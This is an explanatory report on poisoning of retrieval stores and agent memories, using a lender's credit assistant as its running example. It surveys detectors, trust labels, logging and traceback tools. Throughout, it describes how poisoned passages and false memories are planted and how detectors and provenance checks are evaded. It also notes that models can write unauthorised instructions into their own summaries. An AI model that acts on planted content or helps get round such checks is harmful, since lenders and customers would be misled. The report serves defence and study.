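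A broader retest shows how much published detection results depend on the way researchers write the poisoned passages. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) took the PoisonedRAG passages for Natural Questions and deleted the copy of the target question from each, changing nothing else. The search still found 93% of them. RAGuard, a published filter, missed 19% of the original passages and 76% of the edited ones. A trivial program that only looked for the question's text missed none of the originals and 88% of the edited ones. Any detector that did well on the original passages may therefore have been detecting little more than the copied question.

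TrustRAG, which looks for tight groups among the retrieved passages, held up better and missed only 7% after the change. However, its grouping step also removed 15% of the sound passages in that test, and 66.5% of them in a collection of financial documents. Sound financial texts naturally resemble each other, so this method would suit a lender poorly. Of the 21 published evaluations that Kumar and Sahaym surveyed, 12 give no false-positive rate for the detector as it would be deployed, so a buyer could not use them to check for this problem.

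A detector scores each passage and flags it as suspicious if the score passes a cut-off. A false-positive rate is informative only at the cut-off the system actually uses. After Kumar and Sahaym changed the length of some poisoned medical passages, their own detector still ranked most of them as more suspicious than the sound ones, but it missed 98.6% of them at its preset cut-off. A cut-off that wrongly flagged 5% of sound passages would have reduced the miss rate to 32.1%. A buyer should ask for the false-positive rate and the miss rate at the supplier's cut-off, and for both to be measured again on the buyer's own documents.

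### When the model forms an answer

RobustRAG, by Xiang and colleagues, limits how much any false passage can affect the answer, without trying to identify the passage. It applies the voting idea to groups of passages. The model answers from each group separately, and the system builds the final answer from the content that enough of those answers share. Like the voting bound, it assumes that only a few of the retrieved passages are bad and that useful genuine ones outnumber them.

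Under that assumption, RobustRAG has a provable minimum accuracy, which Xu and colleagues report as 69% to 71% on one set of multiple-choice questions and 31% to 38% on an open-answer version. The higher minimum on multiple-choice questions is a reason for a lender to phrase automated checks as yes-or-no questions.

In tests by Bin Munir and colleagues, a simplified version of RobustRAG cut attack success on Natural Questions from 67% to 2%. Accuracy was 63%, compared with 76% without an attack. On HotpotQA, accuracy fell to 5% in the main test but was 53% in a smaller run with the same setting, and the researchers could not explain the difference. Some loss is expected on HotpotQA because the method cannot combine facts from two articles when they are in separate groups. The same problem can arise with lending rules when a rule and its exception are in different passages. The method needed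 31 to 36 model calls per question.

Yang, Liang and colleagues report that their strongest attack succeeded 69.2% of the time against RobustRAG and 48% against TrustRAG. The system kept five passages per question, and the reported retrieval score implies that about four of them were poisoned. No method that assumes most passages are sound could be expected to work under those conditions.

Other detectors monitor the model as it processes text. D-SCAN, from *When Context Bites* (2026), measures how the model distributes its attention over words and documents, then uses a simple classifier to detect whether a document receives too much of it. This adds little computation and can identify the document responsible, but it requires access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a model usually don't have. The test results are also hard to apply to a real store, because half the prompts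 were poisoned and two of the five passages in each poisoned prompt were false. Kumar and Sahaym add that the poisoned passages were 119 to 162 words long and the clean ones exactly 100, so counting words would have separated them almost perfectly.

The easiest measure is to instruct the model to examine passages critically, which is one of five defences tested in *DenialRAG* (2026). Korn cites an earlier benchmark in which this lowered the attack success rate from 88% to 62%, so it is worth doing, even though most of the attacks still worked.

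| Point of intervention | Method | Attack success, before and after | Cost to honest use | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | CleanBase | 97% to 6% (HotpotQA) | Flags 4% of sound documents | A single false passage |
| Selection | Reranker | 72.6% to 34.8% (Natural Questions) | None measured; accuracy rose | Passages written to rank well |
| Selection | TRIS | 67% to 3% (Natural Questions) | 2 points of accuracy | Reworded questions |
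| Answer | RobustRAG | 67% to 2% (Natural Questions) | 13 points of accuracy and over 30 model calls | A majority of false passages |

These rows can't be ranked because the models, attacks and numbers of passages differ. Xu and colleagues warn against comparing headline success rates across papers for this reason, and found few defences tested against an attacker who knew about them. The methods also fail in different places, so using two makes sense. For the lender, comparing passages with approved policy at admission and reranking them at selection would probably be a better start than any of the more elaborate filters.

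### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 20 of the lender's 200,000 passages are poisoned. A detector catches 95% of poisoned passages and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones, which would be better than most of the results above. It finds 0.95 × 20 = 19 of the poisoned passages. It also flags 1% of the other 199,980, or about 2,000. The share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{19}{19 + 2{,}000} \approx 0.0094$$

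or just under 1%. The detector isn't at fault. Sound passages outnumber poisoned ones by about 10,000 to one, so even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than genuine finds. To make half the flags right, the detector could wrongly flag only about one sound passage in 10,000.

In CleanBase, the store for Natural Questions held 2.68 million clean documents and 500 poisoned ones. At the published error rates, its detector would catch about 450 of the poisoned documents but also flag about 48,000 clean ones, so again just under 1% of the flagged documents would be poisoned.

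Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens to a flagged passage. If software deletes it automatically, the lender loses 2,000 sound passages to get rid of 19 bad ones. If people read the flagged passages at two minutes each, they need about 67 hours, compared with more than 6,600 hours for the whole store. A one-time review is a good use of a week or two of staff time, provided the reviewers stay alert through so many false alarms.

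Screening only new passages makes each flag more likely to be right, if the older passages are already clean. Suppose the lender adds 2,000 passages in a month and all 20 poisoned ones are among them. The detector again finds 19, but it raises only about 20 false alarms, so nearly half the flags are right. If only one of the 2,000 is poisoned, the share drops to about 5%, and in a month without an attack every flag is false. Even so, reading 20 flagged passages takes only 40 minutes a month, so the lender still has time to check them.

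Checking new passages only works if "new" includes edits, restored backups and direct database writes. The check also has to finish before the assistant can read the passage. Otherwise, in a store that takes in documents continuously, as *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) describes, users can receive passages before anyone has vetted them.

Screening retrieved passages has a different effect. An attacker needs the false passages to appear in searches, so they turn up there more often than their share of the store would suggest. Suppose officers ask 1,000 questions a day, the assistant retrieves ten passages for each, and five of those 10,000 are poisoned. The detector catches nearly all five and raises about 100 false alarms, so between 4% and 5% of flags are right. That is better than under 1%, but the alarms now arrive every day. They also affect ordinary work, because about one question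 in ten would lose at least one sound passage if the software removed everything it flagged:

$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 0.096$$

The lender can narrow the check further to subjects where a wrong answer does serious damage. If 50 of the day's questions concern income evidence and all five poisoned passages appear there, the detector screens 500 passages and raises about five false alarms, so about half of the passages it flags are poisoned. However, the check doesn't cover subjects that the lender didn't think to list.

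Requiring two detectors to agree could reduce false alarms. If their errors were unrelated, a full scan would find 18 of the 20 poisoned passages and raise only about 20 false alarms. The improvement would probably be much smaller in practice, because two detectors that both look for unusual similarity will tend to flag the same unpoisoned product sheets.

### When honest sources disagree

Many detectors treat disagreement between passages as a sign of poisoning, but passages in a clean store often disagree too. The lender's credit handbook might require three months of payslips while a guide for mortgage officers requires two, because different teams wrote them for different loans. Kumar and Sahaym tested a filter that keeps the largest set of retrieved passages that don't contradict each other. Across four collections, it removed 18.5% to 53% of the clean passages and missed 79% to 100%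 of the poisoned ones. One likely reason it missed so many is that the poisoned passages agreed with each other, so they could form the largest consistent set.

Leaving detection to the model is not much safer. Korn's simply written false passages reasonably approximate honest errors in a retrieval store. When ordinary RAG retrieved one for a question it would otherwise have got right, it answered wrongly 49.3% of the time. The agentic design did so only 14.9% of the time, which makes it a sensible choice against everyday mistakes. But few systems told the user that their sources conflicted. Under the published attack, an automated judge found that ordinary RAG gave the right answer and pointed out the contradiction in 7.5% of cases. That figure is too high, because about half of the judge's findings of this kind were wrong.

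The debate design, by contrast, was too cautious. It gave no definite answer to 41.4% of questions even when nobody had tampered with the store, although Korn cautions that the original version may do better. For the payslip rule, the best response is probably to show the officer both passages with their dates and owners. This takes the officer a minute, and the software doesn't have to decide which passage is right.

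A true minority view is harder to protect. Suppose nine old product sheets say self-employed applicants need one year of accounts, and a single new memo correctly says two. A filter that keeps the largest group may discard the memo, and a vote would go nine to one against it. The same mechanism defeats a lone attacker, so the lender can't have that protection without risking the loss of correct passages. It can limit the damage by exempting documents from the credit-policy team from any majority rule, and by never letting software delete a passage just because it is outnumbered.

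An outdated rule causes trouble because the strongest attacks imitate a legitimate correction. The published attack in Korn's tests presents the true answer as out of date and the false one as the latest information, just as a genuine policy update does with the old and new rules. TRIS spares passages with evidence of a legitimate update, so a convincing false update might pass its third step. The text alone can't reliably distinguish a false update from a genuine one, but the provenance record can if it shows which document replaced which, from what date and on whose authority. The lender should remove the old rule from the index when the new one takes effect, so that the model never receives both.

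Some rules appear in only one authoritative document, so voting has only one useful vote and a search for similar passages finds none. *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) describes a detector that combines five signals, including suspicious phrases, odd formatting and contradictions within and between documents. By design, it cannot detect a changed value in an otherwise unchanged sentence. For example, if someone lowers the minimum monthly income in the credit policy from €2,000 to €1,000, the sentence still reads normally.

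A hash would reveal that change if it was made after approval, but otherwise only someone who knows the right figure can find it. The lender could ask the owner of each such document to confirm its key figures every few months, starting with those used to decide whether a customer gets a loan.

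## Finding false memories and limiting what they can cause

A credit policy has an owner who can confirm its figures, but most of the credit assistant's memory does not. The assistant wrote the notes itself from whatever it was reading at the time, and its summaries often leave out where a statement came from. A false note can go weeks without affecting a decision. When it does contribute to a bad one, the assistant may save that decision as an example to follow.

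### From web page to precedent

Suppose a loan officer asks the assistant what an applicant's employer does. One of the web pages it reads contains a false claim that lenders accept a letter from this employer instead of payslips. The assistant leaves the claim out of its answer because the officer only asked about the business. But at the end of the session, it summarizes what it has read and saves a note: "For this company's employees, a letter from the employer replaces payslips."

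The note summarises the page correctly and contains no command, web address or odd wording. *MemLineage* (2026) points out that a summary of planted text looks the same as a summary of genuine text unless the system has recorded its origin.

Six weeks later, another employee of the same company applies for a loan with a different officer. The assistant finds the note and tells the officer that a letter is enough. The officer, who has never seen the web page, approves the loan. The assistant then saves the case, so the next search returns two memories that agree, one of which records an officer's actual decision. After a few more cases, the assistant may form a general lesson, as it did with the broker's sheet.

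Dash and colleagues identify several weaknesses that make this possible. Agents typically save whatever the model decides to save, without checking it first. When an agent condenses a long session, it tends to treat repetition as a sign of importance, so a false statement that appears in several sources is more likely to survive. A model also can't reliably tell which text in its prompt a statement came from, so asking the assistant afterwards where it learned about the letter probably won't help.

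A false memory can look plausible to a reviewer who reads it when the assistant saves it. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang et al., 2025) cites a benchmark in which even advanced model-based detectors missed 66% of poisoned memories, often because the entries looked harmless on their own. In the paper's example, a rule to prioritize urgent-looking emails seems reasonable, but it also leads the assistant to prioritize fraudulent emails that look urgent.

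A model can also write unauthorised instructions into its own summaries, so a memory isn't trustworthy just because the agent wrote it.

### Demonstrations and observed use

MINJA (2025), one of the best-known early attacks, worked through ordinary conversation with an agent and needed no direct access to its memory. According to *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), it got false records into memory in over 95% of attempts and changed the agent's behaviour in 70%, but under idealised conditions. In new tests on agents that work with health records, the attack was much less effective when the memory already held genuine records. The lender's assistant has a memory full of earlier cases, which should help in the same way. If none of those cases cover a subject, such as an unfamiliar employer, the assistant is probably about as exposed on that subject as an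 agent with an empty memory.

Later tests used agents closer to real products. Dash and colleagues attacked OpenClaw and HERMES through the material the agents read, without access to their memory and without knowledge of the model, and succeeded about half the time on average. The attacks worked more often on agents that wrote and reread memories more readily. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) tested five designs for personal assistants that read email. The agents stored the false content in about 98% of attempts, and it took effect in about 60%.

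In all these cases researchers attacked systems they had set up themselves. There is less evidence of attacks outside research. Dash and colleagues list incidents involving Google's Gemini, Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Azure, but the Gemini and Bedrock cases were also demonstrations by security researchers. For the third, they cite a 2026 report by Microsoft's Defender security team, which describes companies trying to plant recommendations in the memories of AI assistants. Their motive resembles that of the broker with the false product sheet. These attempts don't prove that any assistant changed its advice, but they mean a lender should expect this kind of manipulation from ordinary businesses as well as from criminals.

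### Checks at writing time

*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of defences so far, covering 1,227 human-reviewed cases, ten models and three memory designs. It ran each case with and without the false memory and counted how often the agent gave the answer the attacker wanted. Without false memories, the agents answered about 94% of the questions correctly. With false memories and no defence, they gave the attacker's answer 62.6% of the time. Newer models were not reliably safer, since GPT-5 had the highest rate of the ten (66.9%) and GPT-4o the lowest (54.7%), although the test included none of the strongest models of late 2026.

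The cases fall into three groups. In direct corruption, a single record is false or harmful on its own, such as a note that returning customers need no income check. In combined corruption, several records mislead only when the agent reads them together, such as one note that a product belongs to a pilot scheme and another that the scheme needs no income check. A dormant record has no effect until a particular situation arises, such as the last week of a quarter.

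| Defence | Direct | Combined | Dormant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Consistency check before writing | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| A model judges each record before writing | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Preference for reliable sources at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Several defences together | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

The consistency check prevented nearly 90% of direct corruption, but only 56% of combined corruption and 64% of dormant corruption. The harm in those two groups doesn't exist yet when the check runs, so stopping it would require rejecting many records that appear harmless.

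Preferring reliable sources, by contrast, barely affects direct corruption but works well on combined corruption, probably because the attack fails if the search leaves out even one of the necessary records. This difference is a good reason to use several defences, and combining them reduced accuracy on ordinary tasks by less than one percentage point. However, the researchers fixed their cases in advance, so the rates don't cover an attacker who adapts to the defence.

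Memory designs that kept text as intact passages were the most vulnerable, and those that split it into separate facts were less vulnerable. False content from tools or other agents did more damage than false content typed by a user, which suggests that the lender should check what the assistant reads on the web more strictly than instructions from the lender's officers.

To confirm that a memory really caused an answer, Gao and colleagues removed it and ran the question again. If $r$ is the original answer, $r_{-i}$ the answer without memory $i$, and $d$ a measure of how different two answers are, the influence of one memory and the interaction between two are

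$$\Delta_i = d(r, r_{-i}), \qquad \Omega_{ij} = \Delta_i + \Delta_j - d(r, r_{-ij})$$

where $r_{-ij}$ is the answer without either. Take the two notes about the pilot scheme, and let $d$ be 1 if the answer changes and 0 if it doesn't. Removing either note corrects the answer, and so does removing both, so the interaction is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Two memories with unrelated effects would score 0.

In the lender example, the note about the employer's letter and the case saved later each support the same wrong answer. Removing only one leaves the answer unchanged, so the same formula gives each an influence of 0. Removing both corrects the answer, and the interaction is −1. An investigator who tests memories one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither contributed to the error.

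### Comparing memories with one another

Since many false memories look harmless alone, Wei and colleagues compare each one with related memories when the agent is about to use it. Their system works in four steps:

1. The agent retrieves several memories related to the request, four by default.
2. For each memory, a model writes out the reasoning that would follow from that memory, and software reduces this to a short chain of steps.
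3. The system scores how far each chain departs from the others and drops the memories whose chains depart too far.
4. It keeps the rejected chains as "lessons" in a separate store. Before acting, the agent compares its plan with these lessons and reconsiders if they are similar.

If three earlier cases lead to "ask for payslips" and the note leads to "accept the letter", the system drops the note. It also stores the bad reasoning, which should keep later decisions from repeating the error.

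In its summary for the 2026 ICML conference, *A-MemGuard* reports that its system cuts attack success by over 95%. That figure holds for one measurement, the attack's success at the retrieval stage on a health-record agent, which fell from 100% to about 2% or less. The attack still changed the final result, which is what matters to a lender, in 6% to 36% of cases, depending on the model and the search method. Against an attack that works through conversation and builds on its own results, the success rate fell from about 67% to about 25%. With the defense, accuracy on ordinary health-record tasks ranged from one percentage point higher to 12 points lower. The tests used two small models that are now old, GPT-4o-mini and an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

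*MAFIA* (2026) later ran the official A-MemGuard checker on hospital records with a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, and got worse results. In six of the nine pairs of tests, the checker flagged 59% to 78% of the retrieved false memories, but it also flagged 40% to 48% of the sound ones, which the agent would then lose.

The method also assumes that most of the memories are sound. Retrieving more of them helps by making the majority clearer. In one configuration, the attack succeeded 42% of the time when the agent retrieved two memories and 4% when it retrieved eight. But *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) points out that the comparison fails once the store contains enough consistent false entries to form the majority. The lender's assistant could reach that point without further help from an attacker, by saving each bad decision as a new case.

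A memory with nothing to compare it to is another problem. *MemForm* (2026) uses an adapted version of A-MemGuard that skips the check when there is only one record. It rightly doesn't declare that record safe, but the agent still uses the unchecked memory. Torres and colleagues add that the method doesn't suit plain facts, such as a customer's new email address, because these have no chain of reasoning to compare. The method therefore seems best suited to agents that handle many similar cases, and of little use for one-off facts.

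### Using metadata, and the bound on false alarms

*MemShield* (Deshmukh, Das and Kiran, 2026) examines how memories entered the store. Each memory carries its writer, the time of writing and a context tag, such as a session. Someone who plants several memories often does so from one account within a short time. For each group of memories that a search returns, the software calculates the share of pairs written close together in time, the overlap between writers, and the largest share with the same tag.

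In the example, the search returns four memories, three of which the same writer added within four seconds in one session. Three of the six pairs are close in time (0.50), the four memories come from two writers (0.50), and three of the four share a tag (0.75). The combined score is 0.91, above the cut-off of 0.78, so the system flags the group without reading the memories' text.

If a group passes, a language model estimates how likely each memory is to be malicious, and the system compares the highest estimate with a second cut-off. The researchers set this cut-off using $N$ groups that they know to be clean, which gives a mathematical limit on false alarms:

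$$P(\text{false alarm}) \le \alpha + \frac{1}{N+1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the rate the operator aims for. With $\alpha$ at 5% and 30 clean groups, the limit is 0.05 + 1/31, or about 8.2%. The 1/31 is the chance that a new group scores highest by luck when it comes from the same source as the 30 clean ones. With 200 clean groups the limit would fall to 5.5%. The calculation assumes that future clean groups resemble the sample, so the lender would have to set the cut-off again after a new product or a change in how the assistant writes notes.

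The limit covers only the language model's part. The metadata stage has its own cut-off, which about 5% of clean groups exceed by design, so together the two stages could wrongly flag about 13%. The Deshmukh and Das abstract reports false-positive rates within 8.2%, but the conference slides report an average of 9.6% and rates above 10% in 23 of 48 test combinations. If officers ask 1,000 questions a day, a 9.6% rate would produce 96 false alarms a day. A buyer should therefore ask for the false-positive rate of the whole system, even when a supplier can prove a limit for one stage.

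The metadata improve detection considerably. The complete system caught 99% of the poisoned groups on average, compared with 38% for the language model alone. Detection fell to 73% when the attacker used several writers and to 47% when the attacker disguised all three signals. Deshmukh and colleagues exclude attacks with a single planted memory, so the system probably would not catch the note about the employer's letter. It might well flag an honest officer who enters a week's cases on Friday afternoon.

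Metadata help only if the attacker can't change them. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026), another defence of this kind, assumes that the records of writer and origin are trustworthy and doesn't test what happens if someone forges them. Software outside the model should therefore write these records and keep them where the agent can't edit them. Signing each memory isn't enough. According to *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026), a signature proves only that an authorised component wrote the entry, and that component could be a hijacked plugin. The credit assistant is also an authorised component, so its false note would carry a valid signature.

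### Logging what the agent reads

An operator can also monitor a log of the agent's tool calls. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, found that what the operator can learn about memory from this log depends on whether it records memory reads.

In Leong's tests, a poisoned memory contained an address, and the attack succeeded if the agent sent information to that address. When the agent had to call a memory tool to get the address, the log showed a memory read before the transmission in all 289 successful attacks. When the surrounding software put the memory's text straight into the prompt, the log showed no such read. In one comparison using the same model, this read appeared in all 80 successful attacks with the tool and in none of the 141 without it.

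By this reasoning, a log of tool calls could show which memories OpenClaw looked up, but not which ones influenced HERMES, which loads its whole memory automatically. To cover HERMES as well, the operator can log every memory that the software adds to a prompt. Leong notes that standard monitoring formats already have record types for this. For the lender, an entry with the memory's identifier, its version and the officer's question would be enough to show later that the note about the letter was in the prompt.

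Such a log is useful to an investigator but works badly as an alarm, because agents also look something up before sending a message when nothing is wrong. This pattern appeared in 24.7% to 57.6% of harmless sessions in tests with 13 models. If 1% of sessions were attacks, at most 3.85% of the alarms would be right, for the same reason that most alarms in a large retrieval store are false. In one test, a rule that checked whether the recipient was outside the company flagged all 129 legitimate external business emails. Combining the two rules still flagged 45%. Leong has withdrawn an earlier recommendation to use the pattern as a first filter.

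### What false memories cost, and what the defence costs

Most of these studies count successful attacks. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) instead measures how useful the memory remains, because false memories can crowd out genuine ones even when the agent doesn't repeat the attacker's claim. A defence can also make a memory useless when there is no attack. The paper tests Aegis, an open-source memory system from Karunanidhi's own company, which makes the unflattering results more credible.

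The tests used 120 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark whose answers are buried in long chat histories of roughly 250 exchanges each. For every question, Karunanidhi had a model write three short exchanges that stated a wrong answer in ordinary language. These 360 false memories made up 1.2% of all memories. The agent retrieved 15 memories per question, and a false memory ranked first every time. The agent's share of correct answers fell from 85% to 30%.

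Aegis screens everything before storing it. It checks the format, looks for passwords and other sensitive data, searches for known patterns of prompt injection, and can use a language model to judge the content. On separate tests, the full system caught 83% of the prompt injections hidden in outside content and wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless sentences containing suspicious words. It accepted all 360 false memories. These contained a wrong fact but no instructions to detect, and a program would need the correct fact already to recognise the error. This doesn't conflict with the good results for direct corruption in MemPoison, where the false records were openly harmful and a consistency check could compare them with other information.

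The remaining defence was to rank memories from untrusted channels lower. Aegis adds up several weighted values for each memory, of which two matter here:

$$\text{score} = w_s \times \text{similarity} + w_t \times \text{trust} + \dots$$

Trust is 0 for untrusted outside content and 0.7 for the user's own conversations. If everything else is equal, an untrusted memory still ranks above a trusted one when its advantage in similarity is greater than

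$$\frac{0.7 \times w_t}{w_s}$$

As shipped, Aegis used $w_s = 0.60$ and $w_t = 0.15$, so an advantage of 0.175 could cancel the penalty. The false memories repeated the wording of the questions and had an advantage of 0.32. The agent answered 31.7% of the questions correctly with this defence and 30% without it. This difference could easily be due to chance, since a defence with no effect would produce one at least this large 80% of the time ($p = 0.80$).

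Karunanidhi then changed the weights to $w_s = 0.45$ and $w_t = 0.35$, which raised the necessary advantage to 0.544. The agent got 47.5% right, and false memories rarely ranked first. But similarity can't exceed 1, so a trusted memory with a similarity of 0.46 will outrank any untrusted memory, however relevant. In a long history about one person, some trusted memories will almost always be that similar. The higher weight therefore worked by excluding nearly all untrusted memories, as two further tests confirmed.

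| Test | Correct with no weight on trust | Correct with the higher weight |
|---|---|---|
| Attack; only the false memories are untrusted | 30.0% | 47.5% |
| Attack; many harmless memories are also untrusted | 31.7% | 70.0% |
| No attack; the memories with the right answers are untrusted | 85.8% | 4.2% |

The 70% in the second test is overly favorable because none of the harmless untrusted memories contained an answer, and removing them also removed distractions. In the third test, the search returned none of the memories that held the answers. The agent said it didn't know in about 96% of its replies, which is at least safer than giving a confident wrong answer.

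The third test is closer to the lender's position than it may seem. Applicants' letters, employers' emails and bank statements all come from outside, and they contain the facts a loan depends on. An assistant that effectively never retrieved them would be secure but of no use to the lender.

Karunanidhi proposes limiting how many of the retrieved memories may be untrusted, but hasn't built or tested this. The limit would have to be low, since the false memories did all their damage from only three of the 15 places in the results. The attacker in these tests didn't try to adapt to the search or the screening, and one who did would probably do better. The tests cover one memory system, one embedding model and one model that read the results, so the exact percentages may not apply to other systems.

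### Limiting what an unverified memory may do

*The Price of Safety* (2026) groups defences by whether they act when the agent writes a memory, when it reads one, or just before a memory affects a decision. Because some false memories will get through, the last group limits what they can cause. For example, the assistant may tell an officer that a web page mentions employers' letters, but it is not allowed to waive the payslips because of that page.

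Louck's design does this with trust labels. Software outside the model labels each memory according to the channel it came through, regardless of its content, and the label determines what the memory may do.

| Origin | Example at the lender | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|
| The user, or an approved tool with trusted inputs | An officer's instruction; a reading from the policy system | May support an action |
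| The agent, working from trusted material | A summary of an approved policy | May inform an answer |
| Outside content, and anything derived from it | A web page; the assistant's note about that page | May appear in an answer with its source, but can't support an action unless someone confirms it |

Text must keep its trust label when it is rewritten. In Louck's design, a summary takes the lowest trust level of anything that went into it, much as a program's level drops in Biba's low-water mark policy. The note about the employer's letter therefore stays untrusted, even though the assistant wrote it and it reads like the assistant's own knowledge. The same rule applies to tools, so if the assistant passes text from a web page to a trusted translation program, the translation is untrusted too.

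The software can't tell which source shaped each sentence the model wrote, so it has to treat a whole summary as untrusted if both an officer's instruction and a web page went into it. The lender could keep more of its memories useful by having the assistant summarise web research separately from the officers' instructions.

Louck also tried the labels on Mem0, a memory system in commercial use that rewrites and merges stored text. The labels survived because the monitoring software keeps its own record of them. In 96 test runs, attacks succeeded half the time without the defence and never with it.

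### Who may raise a label

Louck allows an untrusted memory to lead to action in two cases. Without these exceptions, the lender could not act on anything an applicant sent. The first is confirmation by at least two independent trusted sources, which raises the memory's label. The second is a user's approval, which leaves the label unchanged. Repeating a claim on ten web pages doesn't count as confirmation, and neither does a sentence in the text saying that the finance department has verified it.

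The approval applies once, to one action with an exact recipient and amount, and any change cancels it. An officer could approve accepting a letter for one named application, but the next applicant from the same company would need a new approval. One careless approval therefore can't create a permanent exception, though an officer could still approve each new request carelessly.

Two sources are independent only if they have separate identities, different administrators and no common source of data. If the lender's handbook and its training guide both copy the same policy document, they count as one source. Louck tested this by assuming an attacker controlled some of the trusted sources. No attack succeeded with only one corrupt source. Two corrupt sources that shared an administrator let through 67% of attacks when the software counted them separately, and none when it counted them as one.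 Two independent corrupt sources also let through 67%, and requiring a third source stopped those attacks. Louck recommends two confirmations for routine, reversible actions and three or more for large payments or changes to access rights.

### What the machine-checked guarantee depends on

The computer check of Louck's small model also compared the design with alternatives. It found a successful attack whenever the decision to act depended on a memory's content, or on a link to its source that rewriting could break. In that attack, untrusted text enters the memory, the agent paraphrases it, and the paraphrase leads to an action. Attacks also succeeded when the system didn't label memories as it wrote them. Within this model, the labels are therefore necessary, and they are sufficient when combined with the rules for raising them.

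Experiments with eight models from six companies showed the same pattern. Attacks that disguised the origin of untrusted content succeeded 68% of the time, both with no defence and against a system that scored the content. They succeeded 47% of the time against a system that tracked each memory's sources but lost track of them when the agent rewrote something. None succeeded against Louck's labels, which also stopped all 1,152 attempts based on four attacks published by other researchers. A content detector let through 26% of the attacks when set to allow every legitimate action, and it stopped them all only when set to block every action.

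The design forbids exactly what the tests count as a success, so the zeros are less surprising than they look. They are good evidence that the software enforces its rule, but whether the rule protects a real lender depends on the assumptions behind it.

The labels have to be correct, but if someone takes over a trusted tool, whatever it returns will carry a trusted label. Louck therefore requires two confirmations.

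The software must also track which memory supplied the information for an action. This is easy when an agent copies an account number into a payment form, but harder when the model draws a conclusion from several memories. One of Louck's supporting studies relied on matching text, which an attacker could evade, and Louck acknowledges that a model could assemble a harmful value from separate fragments without the software detecting it. An attacker could exploit this gap through combined corruption, where the checks on new memories are also weak.

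The guarantee covers only actions, and the credit assistant mostly gives answers. It tells an officer that a letter is enough, and the officer approves the loan. If the lender counts only payments and changes to settings as actions, the labels would not stop the bad loan in the example. The lender should therefore put the control at the step where someone records in the lending system that a customer need not provide payslips. That step could require a trusted source for the exemption, whether the officer heard about it from the assistant or elsewhere.

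In the tests, the labels blocked no legitimate action that had two confirmations, and each decision took about a millionth of a second. However, users had to give a one-time approval for every legitimate action based on unconfirmed outside information. When Louck removed the rule that lets independent sources raise a label, the share of tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%.

Nobody has measured how often two independent sources would be available in ordinary business. An applicant's income might appear in both a payroll service's and the tax authority's records, but usually only one document is authoritative for the lender's own rules. If officers have to approve dozens of routine actions a day, they will probably stop reading the requests. The lender would do better to require approval only for a few consequential steps, such as waiving a check, changing the account that receives the loan,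 or applying a lesson from one officer's case to everyone's cases.

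## Tracing, removing and reporting poisoned entries

Suppose an officer notices that the assistant waived the income check for a customer who had just lost their job. The natural reaction is to delete the broker's paragraph. Doing that first would destroy evidence and leave the paragraph's effects in place. A better order is:

1. Preserve the logs and a copy of every store.
2. Find the entry that caused the answer.
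3. Find everything derived from it.
4. Remove those entries, or restore an earlier state.
5. Check that the wrong answer has stopped.
6. Review the decisions that relied on it.
7. Report the incident where the law requires it.

Reporting comes last in the list, but the time allowed for it can start as soon as the lender learns of the problem, so someone should check the deadlines on the first day. In the meantime, the lender can protect customers by hiding the paragraph from the search without deleting it.

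### What the log must contain

*Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) describes a log that lets an investigator reproduce a faulty answer. For each question, it records the identifiers of the retrieved passages, the passages that went into the prompt and their positions in it, the complete prompt, and the answer. For the credit assistant, the lender should also log the memories in the prompt, the earlier conversation and the model version.

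Without the saved text, investigators can find the false passage only if it is still in the store. If the broker replaced the sheet with a harmless version after the loan, investigators who asked the same question again would get the right answer and see no sign of the false passage.

### RAGForensics

RAGForensics, from Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, starts from a question and the wrong answer that a user reported:

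1. The search retrieves the *k* passages most similar to the question.
2. A language model reads the question, the wrong answer and one passage at a time. It judges whether the passage tries to induce that answer, ignoring whether the answer is true.
3. The program sets aside the passages that the model blames and searches again without them.
4. It stops when *k* passages have passed.

With *k* = 10, the model would flag the broker's paragraph in the first round and pass the other nine passages. The second search would retrieve one replacement. If the model passes that one too, the trace ends after 11 judgements.

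In tests with three attacks on three datasets, the method classified 97.4% to 99.6% of passages correctly. It wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the clean passages and missed at most 3.2% of the poisoned ones. By comparison, asking the model which passages it had used missed 17% to 33% of the passages poisoned by the PoisonedRAG attack.

RAGForensics needs only the question, the wrong answer, and access to the search and the store. However, instructions in a passage can mislead the judging model. The method also can't trace untargeted attacks, in which the false passages cause random errors and share no particular answer.

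### Responsibility scores

*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) presents a second tool, RAGOrigin, which uses a score instead of the model's verdict. It first decides how many passages to examine. It ranks the store by similarity to the question and has the model answer from the top *k* passages, then from the next *k*, and so on. It stops once half of the batches tested have not produced the wrong answer. For the lender, the first ten passages would reproduce the error and the next ten probably would not, so RAGOrigin would examine 20.

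Each passage $u$ then gets three scores. $ES$ is its similarity to the question. $SC$ measures how well a small language model can predict the question's words after reading the passage, and $GC$ how well it can predict the wrong answer from the passage and the question. The program converts each score into standard deviations above or below the average, marked with a bar, and takes the mean:

$$RS(u) = \frac{\overline{ES}(u) + \overline{SC}(u) + \overline{GC}(u)}{3}$$

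Suppose the broker's paragraph has values of 1.8, 1.5 and 3.0, which average 2.1. The genuine income policy is about as relevant to the question but doesn't lead to the wrong answer, so its values might be 1.6, 1.5 and −0.4, which average 0.9. Finally, a clustering program splits the passages into two groups by score and identifies the higher-scoring group as the cause of the wrong answer.

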